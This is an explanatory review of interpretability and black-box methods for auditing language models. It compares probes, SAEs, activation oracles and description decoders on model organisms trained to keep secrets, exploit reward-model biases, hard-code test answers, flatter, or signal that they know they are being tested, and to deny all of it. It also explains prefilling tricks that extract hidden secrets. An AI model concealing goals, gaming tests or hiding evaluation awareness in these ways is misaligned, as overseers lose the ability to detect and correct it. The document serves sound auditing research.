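Probes take much less compute than decoders, so it makes sense to run the probe on every conversation and the decoder only on those the probe flags. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a hidden goal. The probe catches 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The decoder confirms 80 percent of real cases and wrongly confirms 10 percent of harmless ones.

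| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | – | 0.1% |
| After the probe | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| After the decoder | 72 | 100 | 42% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds start at 100/99,900. A positive reading from the probe multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and one from the decoder multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives 0.72, or a probability of 42 percent. But the two stages together miss 28 of the 100 real cases, compared with 10 for the probe alone.

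Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two methods' errors are independent, both among real cases and among harmless ones. The decoder's 10 percent false-alarm rate would normally come from a test on ordinary conversations, but the 999 harmless conversations that reach it all have activations that the probe misclassified. If the decoder wrongly confirms half of those instead of a tenth, about 500 false alarms remain and only 13 percent of the confirmed cases are real.

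A probe and a decoder are likely to share errors because they read the same activations and can pick up the same cue. In one benchmark used by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the target model's behaviour with an AUC of 0.973, and that cue was available to every method tested. If such a cue stops predicting the behaviour, a probe and a decoder that both rely on it will fail on the same cases. Dependence can also help, because the real cases the probe catches may be the obvious ones, and the decoder would then confirm more than 80 percent of them.

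The decoder's error rates should therefore be measured on conversations that the probe has flagged. With 8 percent of these real, a random sample of 200 would contain about 184 false alarms and 16 real cases. That is enough false alarms to tell whether the decoder wrongly confirms 10 percent of them or 50 percent, but a good estimate of how many real cases it misses would require a larger sample.

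## What happened when several methods were tried on the same models

To measure a method's error rate, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They don't know what hidden properties an ordinary model may have, so they train models to have a specific one and test which methods find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

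In an auditing game, an auditor tries to discover a model's hidden property with a fixed set of tools. People were the auditors in the first games, but a person who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Many recent games use a language model as the auditor because it can start afresh with each set of tools.

Most games also include black-box tools, which use only the target model's input and output text. These tools are the most important baseline for someone choosing a method, because there is little reason to read activations if questioning the model works just as well.

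### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word. The User Gender models answer personal questions as though the user were a particular gender, either male or female. The third kind follows a base64-encoded instruction, such as "reply in Polish", without revealing it.

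The auditor was a language model smaller than the target. It saw one exchange with the target and the output of one tool. It then had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. In the harder version of the game, the prompts were direct requests for the secret, and the target usually refused.

Black-box tools did best. One of them, prefilling, supplies the first words of the target's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the target continue. A variant makes the target write the user's next message, in case it learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. With these tools, the auditor found the gender and the instruction more than 90 percent of the time. They did worse on Taboo, where fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but asking for the word in another language helped.

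The white-box tools, which read activations, included SAEs and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the target's final output step to an activation from a middle layer, which gives the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Both tools helped the auditor with the gender and the instruction, though less than prefilling did. Hardly any tool worked on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without recalling its secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret.

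Karvonen and colleagues later tried their Activation Oracles on these models and beat the earlier white-box results on all three secrets. On Taboo, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the logit lens, the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the logit lens, again the best earlier white-box method, scored 52 percent. On gender, the best earlier white-box method had been SAEs. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks.

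The oracle may not account for the whole gap on Taboo. The software scored the oracle's answers directly, but the earlier tools' output first went to a 4-billion-parameter auditor, which might have missed the clue. The earlier paper also trained models on three secret words, while the oracle's test used twenty, so the two figures may come from different sets of models.

Settings affected the results as much as the choice of method did. When an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions read the whole prompt, it did about as well on Taboo as the logit lens. It did much better only when it read one well-chosen token. On gender, a similar oracle scored 91 percent with the best learning rate and 65 percent with the second best. The earlier white-box methods had also been tuned by hand for each task.

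The results also depend on how the target model is trained. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated conversations. The activations became biased towards the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on Taboo. They added ordinary chat to the training data for the final versions to prevent this.

### Models trained to give bad advice

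In another test, Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations and the original's. An auditing agent read the oracle's answer and wrote a hypothesis about what had changed.

The oracle averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as the existing Activation Difference Lens, which interprets the same activation differences using Patchscopes and steering. Both did slightly better than black-box questioning. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the bad advice, and a higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model more generally. The two methods may have tied because there was little general misbehavior to find, since half of the training data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models behaved badly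 outside its subject.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues reported a higher NLA score on similar fine-tunes, but those were copies of an older Qwen model, so the score doesn't show that NLAs are better at this task.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test tools on a wider range of behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. Half imitated replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the other half also learned from confessions marked as bad examples, which made them more secretive.

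The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each combination of target model and tools.

With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were again black-box:

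| Technique | Auditor writes the prompts | A second language model writes many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text without the chat format | About 35% | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the reply | About 35% | 51.6% |

The techniques added nothing until a second model took over writing varied prompts. Without this help, the auditor never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

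The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the target had been trained:

| Target learned the behaviour from | Confessions used as bad examples | White-box tools compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | No | About the same |
| Documents | Yes | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Yes | 3.8 points worse |

Oracles were among the strongest white-box tools and did better than conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

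The methods can be compared directly on one target model, which had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, 8 using SAEs and 14 using oracles. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. Prefilling and plain-text continuation with a second model each succeeded in 15 runs, so the white-box tools had no advantage even in this favourable case.

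This target was also one of twelve that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. None of the twelve was trained on confessions marked as bad examples. The tools may therefore be partly fitted to the kinds of target they did best on.

The set-up may also understate what SAEs and oracles can do. Both read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might not bring out a behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. The oracle read one token at a time, although *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that the original oracle did much better on some questions when it read more than one.

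A correct reading doesn't help if the auditor misses its significance, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the cheating.

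A tool can also mislead the auditor. Steering the target with an "honesty" vector lowered the auditor's success rate to 22.3 percent. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated those instead.

That result changed when other researchers rebuilt the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used new examples to find the honesty direction and applied it differently. On the document-trained models, the paper reports that the auditor succeeded in 83 to 91 percent of runs with the new tool, compared with 35 to 39 percent with the original and 42 to 44 percent without steering. The new tool is about as good as the best black-box tool, which scored 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups of document-trained models. Steering changes activations instead of reading them, but the result suggests that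 one implementation's low ranking is not enough reason to dismiss SAEs or oracles.

### Anthropic's auditing game

None of these comparisons included a description decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained in 2025 to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes and avoiding recommending doctors, and to conceal that it was doing so.

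The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of these habits, not just notice the chocolate. Its report had to establish that the target had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The auditor could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target to show one of its habits, then read NLA descriptions that described it as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for their common cause. It didn't reliably help in any condition.

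The SAE's failure depends on its training data. In an earlier version of the game, auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. This time, both the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text. But the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights, unlike the SAE's, already contained knowledge of the Oxford study.

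This also makes it unclear where the NLA's descriptions came from. The target may have been representing reward-model bias when it added the chocolate. Or the activation may have represented only an odd use of chocolate, and the verbalizer may have added the explanation from what it had itself learned about the study. Repeating the game with a verbalizer copied from the original Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish these possibilities. The descriptions are useful to an auditor either way, since the target does know about the study, but only the first possibility would show that this knowledge was active when the target added the chocolate.

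The researchers also had information that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the usual depth, their descriptions often mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found. It helped auditors who could search all of the target's training data, but not those who could search only the part containing the invented documents. Auditors in the second group often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was mostly a distraction for them.

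### Evaluation awareness without labels

In these games, the property is the same in every conversation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can vary between prompts, so each case needs its own label.

Models' own remarks are an unreliable substitute for reading their activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

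Anthropic used an NLA to check whether Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested without saying so. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16 percent of conversations from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent on real conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for training.

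Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a conversation as aware if at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that a language model judged to show awareness. They call this rule arbitrary, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. If each description independently has a probability p of being flagged, the share of conversations counted as aware is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A result of 16 percent then corresponds to a p of 0.35 percent. With 10 tokens per conversation instead of 50, the same p would give about 3 percent, and with 200 tokens it would give about 50 percent. Real flags are probably clustered, so these figures are only illustrative, but they support the researchers' advice to use such rates only for comparing conditions.

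Nobody knows in which of these conversations Opus suspected a test. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge counted a description containing "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of suspicion, but Opus may only have recognised a familiar kind of problem.

Asking the model afterwards might also reveal its awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a follow-up question lets the model connect clues it hadn't connected before, and because a deceptive model might lie. They did not compare the two methods on cases with known answers.

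### Evaluation awareness with a label for each case

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their replies when they think they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol serves as the label, and a method succeeds if it predicts from earlier activations whether the symbol will appear.

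How often the symbol appears does depend on what the model is told. It appeared in less than 1 percent of replies on every dataset when the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0 to 94.3 percent when the prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation.

Without such a statement, the symbol mostly marks exam-style questions. It appeared in 99.7 percent of replies to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had written that it was answering a test question, but not where Qwen had written that someone might be testing its intentions. It hardly ever appeared on agentic tasks, even when the system prompt stated that the task was an evaluation. The symbol therefore gives little information about the kind of suspicion that matters most in safety tests.

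The researchers tried 10 linear probes, 18 ways of scoring an oracle's answers and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens. The Jacobian Lens, a relative of the logit lens, approximates the effect of the remaining layers before turning an activation into words. The researchers used it to measure how strongly the activation pointed to words about evaluation. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason.

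| Dataset | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle | Oracle's base model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation-awareness tests) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers (evaluation-awareness tests) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

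No method did well on all four datasets, and on Triggers none was clearly better than chance. The BBH scores are less impressive than they look because, as mentioned earlier, a prompt's first word is almost enough to predict the label. The medians are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers used the same results to choose the best version of each method. They chose from more versions of the Jacobian Lens than of the probes, so its lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

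Judging by the last column, training seems to have added little to what the oracle could detect. An AUC well below 0.5 means a method ranks cases in the wrong order, and reversing its scores turns an AUC of x into 1 − x. Reversing the untrained model's scores would give a median of 0.638, slightly above the oracle's 0.632. Knowing to reverse them would require labelled cases, but the researchers also used labels to choose the oracle's best version. Even without a reversal, the best of the untrained model's 18 versions had a median of 0.580.

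These results don't show that the information was missing from the activations. The researchers built all the methods on the original Qwen so that none could learn what the symbol meant, then applied them to the altered copy. A probe trained on the symbol itself would help show how much of that information the activations contained. The model might also recognise some tests only later, while reasoning, although readings taken then were mostly no better.

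The study did not test SAEs or NLAs, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the NLA readings on Opus 4.6. Those readings also concern a different model and include other kinds of suspicion. Running an NLA on the Qwen model would directly test whether such readings can identify individual cases.

### How close anyone has come to a full comparison

None of these studies tests an ordinary trained probe, an SAE and a natural-language decoder on the same labelled task. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) comes closest. It compares a public SAE and a public Activation Oracle for Gemma-2-9B with HARP, a method in which a language-model agent builds its own probes.

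| Comparison | Probe | SAE | Question-answering decoder | Description decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-keeping models | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AuditBench | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's auditing game | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation-awareness model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| HARP | Built by an agent | Yes | Yes | No |

HARP starts from 26 million stored activations, each with the text around it. The agent is given a new activation, but not the text that produced it. It retrieves similar activations, reads their texts and guesses what concept they share. It then takes the average of the relevant activations, or a difference of means, as the direction for that concept. To look for another concept, it removes this direction from the new activation and searches again.

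One task was to detect ten concepts, such as references to JSON objects in programming, in labelled examples. On the hardest examples, which were related to the concept but did not contain it, HARP's AUC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's, though there were only two to eight such examples per concept. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that HARP also beat the SAE, even though the concepts came from labels of features in the same family of SAEs, so the SAE should have had a feature for each one. When listing the main concepts in a passage, HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the other methods.

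The comparison favoured some methods over others. HARP at first did badly on summaries of laws because its database contained few legal texts, so the researchers added some. Being able to do this is an advantage of HARP, as they say, but the SAE and the oracle received no similar help. For the passages, every method read activations averaged over all tokens, which are unlike the oracle's training data. The oracle also read a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, although Karvonen and colleagues had found that a layer halfway through worked better for uncovering secrets.

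Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that SAEs and oracles don't yet provide insights beyond what one could retrieve from their training data. They did not test NLAs. Anthropic's auditing game is a possible exception, because the NLA's output mentioned a study that appeared nowhere in its training text. However, knowledge of the study was already in the NLA's initial weights, and a database of generic text would not have contained it.

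The choice of baseline can also change how SAEs compare with probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found this when they let the probes use every token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to the baseline. To find out how much of the disagreement it explains, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.
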